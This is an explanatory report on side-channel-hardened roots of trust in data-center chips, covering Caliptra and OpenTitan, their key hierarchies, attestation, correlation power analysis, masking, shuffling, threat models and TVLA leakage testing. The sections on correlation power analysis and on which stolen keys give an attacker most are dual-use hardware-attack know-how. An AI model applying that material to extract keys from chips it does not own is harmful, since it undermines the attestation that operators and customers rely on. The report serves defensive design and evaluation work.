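# Side-channel-hardened roots of trust in data-center chips: Caliptra, OpenTitan and the keys they hold

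## Roots of trust in data-center chips and how side channels threaten them

A root of trust is the part of a chip that everything else relies on to behave correctly and that nothing else on the chip checks. In a data center it is usually a small security core that holds a secret unique to that chip. The core starts before the rest of the machine, records what software the machine is about to run, and signs statements about what it recorded. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish hardware designs for such cores, and both designs include defences against side channels, which leak information about a secret through power use, electromagnetic emission or timing. These defences matter because an outsider can trust the core's statements only if nobody else has the key that signs them.

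### Why a server needs one

Before a server's operating system starts, firmware on the motherboard and in the processor, network cards and drives sets up the hardware. Whoever controls that firmware can tamper with everything that loads afterwards. Google (2024), describing the security hardware in its own data centers, lists several ways malicious firmware could get onto a machine. A compromised manufacturer could install it, someone could intercept the machine in transit, or an insider could load it as an update. Google also considers a customer who rents a whole physical machine, finds a vulnerable component and hides in it until the next customer moves in. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious firmware, and checks run by the machine's own software are unreliable because that software may itself be compromised.

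Designers deal with this by making the first step unchangeable. The root of trust begins with code in read-only memory, then can check the digital signature on each piece of firmware and stop if the signature is wrong. Google calls this trusted boot, and a machine that fails the check does not join its production fleet. The root of trust can also record what runs without blocking anything, which is called measured boot. Before each new piece of code runs, the code already running computes a hash of the new code, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The root of trust keeps these fingerprints, or "measurements", where later software cannot erase them, leaving a record of everything that started and in what order.

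Attestation makes that record useful to an outsider. It is a device's signed statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, which the outsider can verify. In a typical exchange, the outsider sends a fresh random number, and the root of trust signs it together with the measurements. The outsider then checks the signature against a certificate that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an answer the machine gave before it was changed.

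An attacker who extracts the signing key can run any firmware and sign the measurements of the approved version. The signature will verify, because a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. The attacker no longer needs the chip, because a program on a laptop can impersonate it, and that program can be copied many times. If the attacker has obtained the permanent secret from which the chip derives its other keys, a firmware update may not repair the damage, and outsiders may have to stop accepting the chip. The same would apply to a governance key, meaning a key on an AI chip that a rule about the chip's use would rely on. Protecting that key would be harder, because the person holding the chip may be the attacker.

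### A separate chip or a block inside the processor

Google's servers use roots of trust both as separate chips and as circuitry built into other chips. Its Titan chip is a separate, tamper-resistant part that sits between the memory holding the boot firmware and the components that load it, including the main processor and the small controller that manages the motherboard. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into the processor, accelerator or drive controller.

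The weakness of a separate security chip is the fairly slow bus that connects it to the rest of the machine. An attacker who can reach the motherboard can tamper with this bus, and Google acknowledges that doing so can get around an external root of trust's ability to detect bad firmware. Embedding the root of trust in the processor makes this attack harder, because an impostor part on the board cannot easily get between the two. This fits Google's wider design principle of treating every connector, cable and circuit board as untrustworthy and drawing the security boundary at the chip package.

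A root of trust on a separate chip can keep working when the rest of the machine does not. Google gives its Titan chips their own power components and reset signals, and says that its latest designs can rebuild a whole machine's firmware from one working Titan. A separate chip can also serve machines whose processors lack a good root of trust. According to the Open Compute Project, an industry body through which data-center operators share hardware designs, motherboard chips became common because the protections inside processors, graphics chips and drives were inconsistent. But a motherboard chip cannot easily attest to what happens inside another company's processor. Confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data even from the cloud operator, requires each chip to prove its own state.

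A root of trust on a small, separate chip with its own power supply gives an attacker a fairly clean signal to measure. One built into a large processor shares its supply with billions of other transistors, whose activity masks some of the signal. But that noise is an unreliable defence, because the root of trust does some of its most sensitive work early in boot, when much of the processor may still be idle, and a small probe held over the right spot can pick up emissions from one part of the chip more strongly than from the rest.

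### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company founded at the University of Cambridge, according to the project. It was announced publicly in November 2019, and lowRISC still looks after it. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024), the project's coalition had nine members by February 2024, including the chipmakers Nuvoton and Winbond, the drive makers Seagate and Western Digital, and ETH Zurich. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has since joined as a security testing partner.

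These partners mainly publish RTL (register-transfer level), the source code of a digital circuit before tools turn it into gates and a physical layout. OpenTitan froze the RTL for its first chip design, Earl Grey, in June 2023. Nuvoton began producing the commercial chip in February 2025, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing it were on sale. The chip can check firmware signatures made with SLH-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Support for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the lattice-based standards that most of the industry is adopting for signatures and key exchange, must wait for a second generation.

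Whether OpenTitan has reached Google's data centers is less clear. In the same announcement, Google said it was preparing the deployment and expected it later in 2026. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, an undated report on laboratory tests of the chip, describes it as "soon in Google data centers" but also as integrated into servers. Google's 2024 architecture document listed OpenTitan beside its Titan chips, but it cannot have meant the Nuvoton part, which was not yet in production. No public confirmation of the deployment had appeared by early December 2026, and the safest reading is that it was planned and probably in progress.

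Caliptra is younger and was aimed at data centers from the start. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, with a draft 0.5 specification and some initial code. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open hardware, hosts the code. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip, but the four founders form the technical committee, which settles major disputes by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark. Intel was not part of the group when version 1.0 appeared in 2024. Intel was promoting its own on-chip technology instead, according to *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024).

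The block has grown since then. Version 1.0 provided identity, measurement and attestation to a chip that otherwise managed its own security. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA and an optional larger subsystem that can serve as the chip's complete root of trust, with a second processor for the chipmaker's own firmware. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL of version 2.1 in October 2025, with ML-KEM and a key-management scheme for self-encrypting drives. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a Microsoft presentation (Kelly, 2025), lists 1,640,145 logic gates for the whole subsystem, about 62% of them in cryptographic hardware. The largest item is Adams Bridge, the accelerator for the lattice-based algorithms, at 521,368 gates, nearly a third of the total. Most of Caliptra therefore consists of circuits that handle keys, and a large part of it implements algorithms whose side-channel behaviour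 engineers have studied for far less time than that of older ciphers.

Caliptra 2.2 was in development in the second half of 2026. In August, the CHIPS Alliance (2026) published a programme for an October conference, with talks on a USB interface for loading firmware and on new verification work for 2.2. However, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* ended at 2.1 in May 2026, and no announcement of a finished 2.2 had surfaced by early December.

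Chips also reach servers long after the RTL is released. When version 1.0 was complete in April 2024, Shah reported that chips containing it would start to appear in 2026. ScaleFlux, which designs storage controllers, has been more specific about products than any other maker. In an October 2024 announcement carried by TechPowerUp (2024), it described its FC5116 as the first solid-state drive controller to integrate Caliptra. Its press release in StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) lists "Caliptra 2.0 compliance" for two more parts, the FC6116 drive controller and the MC600 memory controller, with samples due to customers in the last quarter of 2026.

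Much less is public about processors and AI accelerators. Google told Shah in 2024 that it was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to get it into theirs, but it did not name the chips. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* says AMD's new server processor has an enhanced root of trust, post-quantum algorithms and protection against side-channel attacks. These features are consistent with Caliptra but don't establish that the processor contains it. Kelly's presentation says Microsoft put a security chip in all new Azure servers in 2025. That chip is Microsoft's Integrated HSM, which guards customers' keys and is a separate product from Caliptra.

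The two projects also overlap more than their histories suggest. OpenTitan has a second design, Darjeeling, for building into larger chips, and the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. Caliptra reuses circuit blocks that engineers first wrote for OpenTitan, which saves the Caliptra team some work but means that a flaw in a shared block could affect both projects.

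### How power use gives a secret away

A chip stores the values it is working on in registers, which are rows of one-bit memory cells that update together at each tick of the clock. A cell uses very little energy while it keeps its value, but changing from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 takes a short burst of current to charge or discharge the wires and transistors attached to it. When a register goes from 1010 to 0110, two of its four bits change, so it draws roughly twice as much current as it would if one bit changed. The number of positions in which two values differ is their Hamming distance, and for many circuits it predicts power use well. The bursts of current also produce a magnetic field, so a probe near the chip can pick up similar information without being connected to the power supply.

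One recording of power use or emission during one run of an operation is a trace. A single trace seldom reveals a key, because everything else on the chip is switching at the same moment. But the noise varies from run to run while the key stays the same, and statistics can separate the two. The standard method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which has four steps:

1. The attacker records traces while the chip processes many different known inputs with the same secret key.
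2. For every possible value of a small piece of the key, the attacker works out what the chip would have written into a register for each input, and so how many bits would have changed.
3. The attacker compares each set of predictions with the measured power by means of the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation.
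4. The attacker keeps the guess with the highest correlation and goes on to the next piece of the key.

A toy chip with a 4-bit key shows why this works. The chip combines each input with its secret key, 1011, by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and writes the result into a register that held 0000. For the input 0100 it writes 1111, so four bits change. The table lists six inputs, an invented and slightly noisy power reading for each, and the number of bits that would change under each of three of the sixteen possible keys.

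| Input | Measured power | Changes if key is 1011 | Changes if key is 1111 | Changes if key is 0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0100 | 17 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1011 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0011 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1110 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1001 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The correct key ranks first among the sixteen guesses. The guess 1111 ranks second because only one of its bits is wrong, so most of its predictions are nearly right. Against real ciphers, attackers usually target a later step, where the cipher has scrambled the bits so that a guess with one wrong bit tends to predict about as badly as any other wrong guess.

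CPA is dangerous because it lets an attacker recover a key in small pieces. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for any computer to search, but testing it one byte at a time takes only 256 guesses for each of 32 bytes, or 8,192 in all. Most of the work is in collecting measurements. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation ten times weaker requires about a hundred times as many traces. Most countermeasures therefore try to raise that number until the attack is no longer worth the effort.

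### Masking

Masking counters power analysis by randomizing the values in the registers. The designer splits each secret value into random shares so that no single share reveals it. To mask the secret 1011, for example, the chip draws a random mask, say 0110, and computes 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, where ⊕ stands for XOR. It then works only with the two shares, 0110 and 1101. On the next run the mask might be 1100, and the shares would be 1100 and 0111. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any 4-bit value, so its power use doesn't correlate with the secret, however many traces the attacker collects.

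This protection is easy to lose by accident. If the chip writes the share 1101 into the register that held 0110, the bits that change are 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011, which is the secret. The power use then depends on the number of ones in the secret. The choice of register causes this leak, even though the arithmetic is correct. Such mistakes are one reason engineers test the hardware with statistical methods such as TVLA (Test Vector Leakage Assessment) as well as checking the mathematics.

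Some computations are simple on shares. To XOR two masked values, the chip XORs the first share of one with the first share of the other, does the same with the second shares, and never brings the two halves together. AND, which gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, is harder. Take two secret bits a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁. Multiplying out gives four products:

ab = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

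The chip has to gather these into two new shares. If it puts the first two products into one share, that share equals a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, which simplifies to a₀b, so b is no longer masked. The share is always 0 when b is 0, but it is 1 half of the time when b is 1. An attacker who averages enough traces can see the difference. Every other way of dividing the products also leaves at least one share whose average depends on a, b or the result.

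The remedy is a fresh random bit r, which the chip adds to both sides:

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

Each new share is now random on its own, and XORing the two cancels r and leaves ab. For example, if a = 1 is split into 0 and 1, b = 1 is split into 1 and 0, and r = 1, the new shares are 1 and 0, whose XOR is 1. Each AND needs a fresh random bit. If two ANDs used the same r and a later step XORed their outputs, r would cancel and no longer protect the result. Masking turns one ordinary AND gate into four ANDs, four XORs and a random bit, and in hardware the designer also needs extra registers so that r is added before the products are combined. A cipher contains thousands of such operations, which is why masking takes up so much chip area and why designers are tempted to leave parts of a computation unmasked.

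Masking with two shares is called first-order masking, and it resists an attacker who uses only one point of leakage. An attacker who measures the chip as it handles each share and combines the two readings can still find a relation with the secret. Combining the readings also combines their noise, so the number of traces needed rises steeply on a noisy chip but may not rise much on a quiet one.

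### Shuffling

Shuffling runs equivalent steps in random order without changing the values, so the attacker does not know when each value is processed. For example, a cipher that processes 16 bytes in the same way might start with byte 11 in one run and byte 3 in the next. At any given moment, the target byte is present in only one trace out of 16, on average. This reduces the correlation at that moment by a factor of about 16. Because the number of traces required grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs about 256 times as many.

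Shuffling protects less than that figure suggests, because an attacker can add up the power over all 16 moments, one of which must contain the right byte. This reduces the attacker's extra work to a factor of about 16. The order must also remain secret, and the chip may leak it when generating it or using it to look up addresses in memory. Shuffling takes far fewer resources than masking, since it needs little more than a random order and some control logic. Designers often combine the two, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the two moments whose readings they would have to combine to defeat the masking.

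## The keys the block holds and how they are derived

How much masking or shuffling a key needs depends on what an attacker could do with it and how many traces of it they could collect. Caliptra's keys differ widely in both respects. Each time the chip powers on, it computes a chain of keys from one permanent secret and erases the most valuable ones before it runs any firmware that an update could change.

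The chain follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard for deriving each boot stage's keys from the device secret and measurements of the boot code. Each stage measures the next stage's code and combines that measurement with its own secret to produce the next stage's secret, called a compound device identifier (CDI). According to Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a simple HMAC, which is a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message, is enough to compute the CDI. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but the output does not reveal the key, so a stage can compute the secrets of later stages but not those of earlier ones. Modified firmware gets a different secret because its measurement is different.

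### The device secret and the key that encrypts it

The permanent secret is the Unique Device Secret (UDS). Caliptra keeps a 512-bit encrypted version of it, called the UDS seed, in fuses, which are bits the chipmaker can burn from 0 to 1 but never back. CHIPS Alliance lets the chipmaker generate the seed with Caliptra's own random number generator, an outside machine, or a mixture of the two. Someone who controls the outside machine could keep copies of the seeds or give several chips the same one.

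A 256-bit obfuscation key decrypts the seed. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the chipmaker ideally sets this key just before sending the design for manufacture, which gives every chip of that design the same key. The key can instead come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing variations. CHIPS Alliance allows either but prefers the PUF.

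Caliptra decrypts these secrets only at a cold boot, when the chip starts from power-off. Boot code in its read-only memory (ROM) starts an AES circuit, which decrypts the seed and puts the result, the UDS, in slot 0 of the key vault. The circuit also decrypts the field entropy, a secret that the chip's owner can add, and puts it in slot 1. The ROM then wipes the obfuscation key and both encrypted values from the registers. The obfuscation key does not return until someone switches the power off and on again.

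The key vault is a set of 24 registers, or slots, that Caliptra's cryptographic circuits can read but its processor cannot, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. Software can, for example, tell the HMAC circuit to take its key from slot 6 and put the result in another slot, but it cannot read either value. Each slot also has a tag listing the circuits that may use it. An attacker who exploits a firmware bug therefore cannot simply print out a key. The vault does not protect against a probe, however, because the circuits still have to process the key, and their power use can depend on it.

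### The chain of identities

Caliptra has a series of identities, each with its own keys. For the first four, the chip computes a CDI and derives two key pairs from it, one for ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme in wide use today, and one for ML-DSA. In simplified form, with KDF standing for a key-derivation function built from HMAC, the CDIs are:

- IDevID CDI = KDF(UDS, fixed label)
- LDevID CDI = HMAC(HMAC(IDevID CDI, fixed label), field entropy)
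- FMC alias CDI = KDF(LDevID CDI, fixed label, boot measurements)
- Runtime alias CDI = KDF(FMC alias CDI, runtime firmware measurements)

Each identity then vouches for the next by signing its certificate:

| Key | Who certifies it | What it signs | How long the private key lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The chipmaker | The LDevID certificate | Until it has signed that certificate |
| LDevID | IDevID | The FMC alias certificate | Until it has signed that certificate |
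| FMC alias | LDevID | The runtime alias certificate | Beyond the ROM stage, but out of reach of the runtime firmware |
| Runtime alias | FMC alias | Certificates for DPE keys | While the runtime firmware is in use |
| DPE keys | Runtime alias | Attestations and messages for the rest of the chip | While the chip's measurements match the certificate |

**IDevID** (initial device identity) identifies the chip to its manufacturer. In the factory, the ROM derives the IDevID keys and uses them to sign a certificate request. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the test equipment then passes the request to a hardware security module, a protected machine that holds the chipmaker's signing key. The module checks an HMAC attached to the request, which is meant to prove that the request came from a real Caliptra block, and then signs the certificate. The certificate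 expires on the last day of the year 9999.

**LDevID** (local device identity) is the identity a data-center owner is supposed to rely on day to day. It depends on both the UDS and the owner's field entropy, so it changes when the owner programs new entropy.

**The FMC alias key** belongs to the first mutable code (FMC), the first firmware that an update can change. The inputs to its compound device identifier (CDI) include a hash of that code, the public keys used to verify it, the firmware's security version, and whether debugging is locked. If any of these changes, the chip derives a different key. The runtime alias key works the same way for the main Caliptra firmware.

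**The DICE Protection Environment (DPE)** is a service that lets other parts of the chip use Caliptra's identity. For example, firmware on the main processor can submit measurements of its code and request a key whose certificate lists them. That key can sign an outsider's random number, or the chip's replies in SPDM, a protocol that lets server components authenticate each other. The outsider checks each certificate in turn, from the chipmaker's down to the DPE key's.

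DPE certificates also contain a running record of firmware updates. Suppose a chip boots version A, moves to a vulnerable version B without restarting, and then moves to a repaired version C. A measurement of the current firmware would show only C. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative hash that each update extends and no firmware can roll back. An outsider checking the certificate can then see that B ran and might have tampered with other data.

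Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without a restart, but not its first mutable code (FMC), because a new FMC alias key would need a new certificate signed by LDevID, and Caliptra has already erased the LDevID private key. CHIPS Alliance decided against keeping the IDevID and LDevID private keys after boot because doing so would create a vulnerability.

The ROM derives separate stable secrets from the IDevID and LDevID CDIs and leaves them in the vault for uses that need a secret to stay the same when the firmware changes. It also builds a "key ladder", in which a one-way function derives the key for each security version from the key for the version above it. Firmware at version 5 can compute the keys for version 5 and below, but not for version 6. If version 6 repairs a serious flaw, someone who exploits that flaw in version 5 cannot obtain the version 6 key.

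### What each stolen secret would give

An attacker who extracts the UDS can impersonate that one chip, down to its chipmaker-certified identity, but gets no help with any other.

An attacker can't impersonate a chip with a shared obfuscation key alone, because the key contains no information about any particular chip. But it decrypts the UDS seed of every chip in its class, so anyone who has the key and also reads a chip's fuses, or obtains the factory's record of what was burned into them, can recover that chip's UDS. The fuse contents are useless without the key. If the key comes from a PUF, extracting it exposes only the chip it came from.

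The CHIPS Alliance specification requires designers to treat any key built into the RTL as having low value, "reaching zero value in a number of quarters". An attacker in the supply chain can read such a shared key by cutting open one chip, and its loss will not set off any alarm. The key that authenticates certificate requests in the factory is also a shared secret of this kind. Someone who learned it and could reach the connection to the chipmaker's security module could try to obtain a genuine certificate for an impostor.

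An attacker gains less from keys further down the chain. An attacker with the LDevID CDI could derive the alias keys for any firmware, but only under that owner's LDevID. A stolen runtime alias key can be used to sign only as the firmware that produced it. Once the owner installs new firmware and outsiders stop accepting the old version, the stolen key is useless. The owner can renew the alias keys this way, but not the UDS.

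The fuses also hold values that don't need to be secret, such as the hashes of the public keys that verify firmware. They still need protection from an attacker who might change them or disturb the chip while it compares them with the firmware's keys.

### A UDS stolen before delivery

CHIPS Alliance's specification considers an attacker who obtains a chip's UDS before the chip reaches its owner, perhaps by measuring it in a warehouse or copying it in the factory. The chip is undamaged, and the owner has no sign that anything is wrong.

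An attacker who has the UDS can compute the IDevID CDI and both IDevID private keys. Because the chipmaker has already certified the matching public keys, the attacker can forge a certificate chain in which every signature is valid. The chain starts with a certificate for an LDevID the attacker made up, followed by certificates for alias keys, which can list any firmware, and then certificates for DPE keys.

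The owner cannot replace the IDevID, because it depends only on the UDS, the UDS seed is in fuses that nobody can rewrite, and the chipmaker issues the certificate only once, during manufacturing. At most, the chip can destroy the secret. The CHIPS Alliance ROM specification includes a command that burns all the UDS fuses to 1, which is meant for a chip that is being retired or transferred to a new owner.

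The remedy is field entropy, new random bits that the owner has the chip burn into one of two 16-byte fuse slots when it arrives. At the next reset the chip derives a new LDevID that depends on those bits. The attacker has the UDS but would need up to 2¹²⁸ guesses to find the new bits, and so cannot compute the new LDevID key or any of the alias and DPE keys that descend from it. The owner registers the new LDevID and from then on accepts only statements that trace back to it.

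This works only if the owner registers the right LDevID. Owners usually verify an LDevID by checking the IDevID's signature on its certificate, but in this case the attacker can produce that signature too. If the owner registers new machines over a network that the attacker can intercept, the attacker can replace the chip's real LDevID with a forged one, and the owner will then trust the impostor and reject the real chip. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires the owner to have some other evidence that the LDevID comes from the chip, and recommends programming the entropy in a "clean room environment". A direct cable to the machine in a controlled room would provide such evidence. After registration, the owner should stop accepting the IDevID's signature on any other LDevID unless the chip goes through the whole procedure again.

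The scheme also does not help if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair. LDevID certificates have no revocation service of their own, so owners must either keep a list of the certificates they accept or revoke one higher in the chain. There are only two slots, and a second-hand buyer may find both full. Owners can also leave the slots empty, in which case CHIPS Alliance promises only that the LDevID is no worse than the IDevID.

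Field entropy protects the owner more than anyone else. An outsider who checks only that a chain leads back to the chipmaker will accept a forged chain. To benefit from field entropy, the outsider would need the owner's list of registered LDevIDs and would need to trust the owner to keep it honestly.

### OpenTitan's key manager

OpenTitan organizes its keys around the two parties that control the chip over its life: the silicon creator, which makes it, and the silicon owner, which uses it. The key manager, a hardware block, starts from a root key in one-time-programmable memory and advances through three stages, which produce the creator root key, the owner intermediate key and the owner key. At each stage it feeds the current key and new inputs into KMAC, a keyed hash from the SHA-3 family. Caliptra uses HMAC for this step. One of the inputs is a "software binding value", which the boot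 code sets to tie the keys to particular software. The key manager cannot go back a stage until the chip resets, so software running at the owner stage cannot request the creator root key.

The chip's life-cycle state, which records whether it is in testing, development, production or repair, is another input to key derivation. An engineer who moves a production chip into the repair state gets different keys. When someone unlocks debugging on Caliptra, the hardware clears the vault and replaces the UDS and the obfuscation key with publicly known values, so nothing the chip signs afterwards chains back to the chipmaker's certificate.

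The creator identity corresponds roughly to Caliptra's IDevID. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* specifies a seed for this identity, derived from the creator root key and two constants. The seed is output to a software register where the early boot code can read it, and that code must erase the seed and the private key before the next boot stage. This design relies more on correct software than Caliptra's vault does. The key manager can also load keys directly into OTBN, the coprocessor that runs OpenTitan's public-key cryptography, along wires that software cannot read.

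OpenTitan is more flexible than Caliptra when a chip changes owners. The Earl Grey version of OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* ties the owner identity to both the device and its owner, and this identity is expected to stay the same for as long as that owner has the chip. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the creator or the current owner endorses the next owner's keys, and a completed transfer gives the chip a new owner identity. The owner's secret is in rewritable flash memory, whereas Caliptra's field entropy uses up fuses. The creator identity does not change during a transfer, so a theft of the creator's secrets would be as hard to repair as the theft of a Caliptra UDS.

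### How often each key is used

Each use of a secret can give an attacker another trace. In Caliptra, the most valuable secrets are also the ones the chip uses least:

| Secret | Uses in an ordinary cold boot | Uses after boot |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation key | Decrypts six 16-byte AES blocks | None |
| UDS | One key derivation | None |
| IDevID private keys | One signature each | None |
| LDevID private keys | One signature each | None |
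| FMC alias private keys | Sign the runtime alias certificates | Sign again when the runtime firmware changes; can also sign measurement reports |
| Runtime alias private keys | Sign certificates for DPE keys | Sign again for each new DPE certificate |
| DPE private keys | As the rest of the chip requires | Every attestation or SPDM signature |

A warm reset restarts the block without cutting its power and runs none of the derivations in the ROM, so an attacker has to switch the chip off and on again to get another trace of the UDS. If each cycle took one second, a million traces would take about eleven and a half days. That would slow down an attacker in a warehouse, but someone who owns the chip could easily wait that long.

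The UDS is also protected because its derivation uses the same label at every boot. CPA needs many different known inputs, but repeated traces of this derivation all record the same calculation. An attacker would need another method, such as first studying how a similar chip leaks when it handles known secrets. The IDevID key likewise signs the same LDevID certificate until the owner programs new entropy, because the certificate contains only constants and values that come from the fuses. The next derivation, which produces the FMC alias CDI, is less protected because its inputs include boot measurements that change with the firmware and the keys that signed it.

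When chips share an obfuscation key, each uses it to decrypt a different encrypted seed, so an attacker can combine side-channel traces from many chips.

ML-DSA adds another source of leakage. The vault stores only a 32-byte seed for each ML-DSA key pair, and the accelerator regenerates the private key from the seed whenever it signs. Every signature therefore involves two calculations on secret data, key generation and signing.

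The DPE keys are the most exposed, because an attacker who controls the rest of the chip can repeatedly request signatures on new data without a restart. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra partly to find out whether DPE signing leaks information about the UDS or the CDIs. A stolen DPE key does not reveal the secrets it was derived from, because the derivations are one-way. But the chip derives DPE keys from the runtime alias CDI, so leakage during that derivation could expose the CDI and with it every DPE key that the same firmware can produce. The FMC alias key is also easier to reach than its place in the chain suggests, because the hardware can sign a report of all 32 measurement registers with whatever key is in vault slot 7, where the ROM leaves the FMC alias key for ECDSA.

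Like the UDS, OpenTitan's root key is rarely used, because the key manager needs it only while advancing through its stages after a reset. In both designs, an attacker who only wants to forge a statement from a particular chip may do better to target a frequently used key near the bottom of the derivation chain. That key would work only until the firmware changes, but the attacker could collect far more traces from it than from the permanent secret.

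## What a claim of side-channel hardening means

A chipmaker's claim that a root of trust is "side-channel hardened" means little unless it specifies the type of attacker, how many traces that attacker can record, and which physical chip was tested. A design that protects a DPE key from an attacker who records ten thousand signatures may still leak it to one who records ten million. The same RTL may also leak more on one chip than on another, because the arrangement of wires and gates affects how much leaks.

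Engineers call a chip "hardened" on the basis of any of four kinds of evidence. The first is a proof that a masked circuit is secure in a mathematical model. The second is a statistical test that found no leakage in traces recorded from a chip. The third is a check that the attacks published so far fail. The fourth is a certificate, which a certification body issues after an accredited laboratory evaluates the product. A chip can have any one of these without the others.

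### The attackers that Caliptra and OpenTitan assume

CHIPS Alliance assumes that Caliptra's attacker has unrestricted access to the chip's connectors and ports but does not open its package. Non-invasive attacks are in scope, including measurements of power at the external pins and of electromagnetic emissions at any frequency. Attacks that require removing the package lid, or layers of the chip, are out of scope. CHIPS Alliance lists countermeasures to power and electromagnetic analysis "as strong recommendation" rather than as requirements. It does the same for countermeasures to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip to make it miscalculate.

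The integrator, the company that builds Caliptra into its chip, is responsible for physical-design countermeasures, analog circuits and certification. Its decisions about wiring and power supply affect how much the finished chip leaks, so nobody can determine the leakage from Caliptra's RTL alone.

CHIPS Alliance also assigns an attacker skill level to each secret. For the UDS, the CDIs, the obfuscation key and the identity keys, it assumes a "proficient" attacker, who can use side-channel tools and knows the classical attacks. An "expert" also has a developer's knowledge of the hardware and can probe the inside of a chip. The entries for the encrypted UDS seed list an expert attacker and include an invasive attack on the fuses, even though the same document puts invasive attacks out of scope.

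Excluding lid-off attacks matters because removing the lid lets an attacker hold a probe much closer to the circuit that handles the key. Some processors come without a lid, so an attacker could get the probe that close without removing anything. The attack would then be in scope under CHIPS Alliance's wording.

OpenTitan's designers assume a stronger attacker. OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* covers reverse engineering, physical manipulation of the chip's surface, lasers, and any combination of measurement and fault injection. It includes a malicious owner who studies one device to attack others, and it does not exclude attacks on opened packages. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework*, the project aims for AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Evaluators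 at that level assume an attacker with "high attack potential", which Common Criteria defines by a points score.

### What a proof covers

Proofs about masking usually rely on the probing model, which Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner introduced in 2003. The attacker in this model can read the exact values on any *t* wires of the circuit. The circuit is secure if those *t* values, taken together, have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. Their main result is that any circuit of *n* gates has a secure version whose size grows in proportion to *nt*², as Saarinen (2025) recounts in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*. First-order masking corresponds to *t* = 1.

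The model overstates what an attacker can learn in one respect, because real measurements contain noise. Its basic form also understates it, because it assumes each wire carries one stable value per clock cycle. In a real circuit, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may briefly take values that combine two shares. Registers also leak the difference between their old and new contents.

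Newer tools account for these effects. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* describes how the project uses CocoAlma, a program from Graz University of Technology, to prove that the shares of a secret never combine in a circuit, even during such flickers. But the proof applies only to the arrangement of gates that CocoAlma examined. The software that turns RTL into gates looks for the smallest circuit with the same outputs, and it may reorder or merge the operations that keep the shares apart. lowRISC therefore marks parts of the RTL that this software must not optimize.

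CocoAlma also cannot check how the masking interacts with the generator that supplies its random numbers. OpenTitan's masked AES circuit, including its generator, passed an analysis with PROLEAD, a tool that looks for statistical leakage in simulated circuits, but the outside researchers who helped set up the analysis pointed out a potential weakness in the generator's design. lowRISC replaced the generator before the first production chip was made.

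### How TVLA works

TVLA (Test Vector Leakage Assessment) looks for leakage without trying to recover a key. The tester records two sets of traces. In set A, the chip processes the same fixed value every time, and in set B it processes a new random value each time. If power use does not depend on the data, the two sets should have the same average at every moment. The tester compares the averages with Welch's t-test:

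t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here x̄ is the average power at one moment in a set, s² is the variance (how widely the readings spread around that average), and n is the number of traces. The numerator is the difference between the sets' averages, and the denominator estimates the difference that noise alone would tend to produce. An absolute t-value above 4.5 counts as a sign of leakage.

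Without leakage, noise produces a value that large about once in 150,000 comparisons, so a long operation can fail the test by chance. Saarinen gives an average of 139,150 clock cycles for an ML-DSA signature on Adams Bridge, so a tester who made one comparison per cycle should expect about one false alarm. Testers commonly repeat the test with new traces and count only the moments when the value exceeds the threshold both times.

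More traces can turn a pass into a failure because the bottom of the fraction shrinks as n grows, while a real difference between the averages stays the same. Suppose the difference is 1% of the noise's standard deviation, and both sets have the same size and the same noise:

| Traces in each set | Expected t-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 | Pass |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | Pass |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | Fail |

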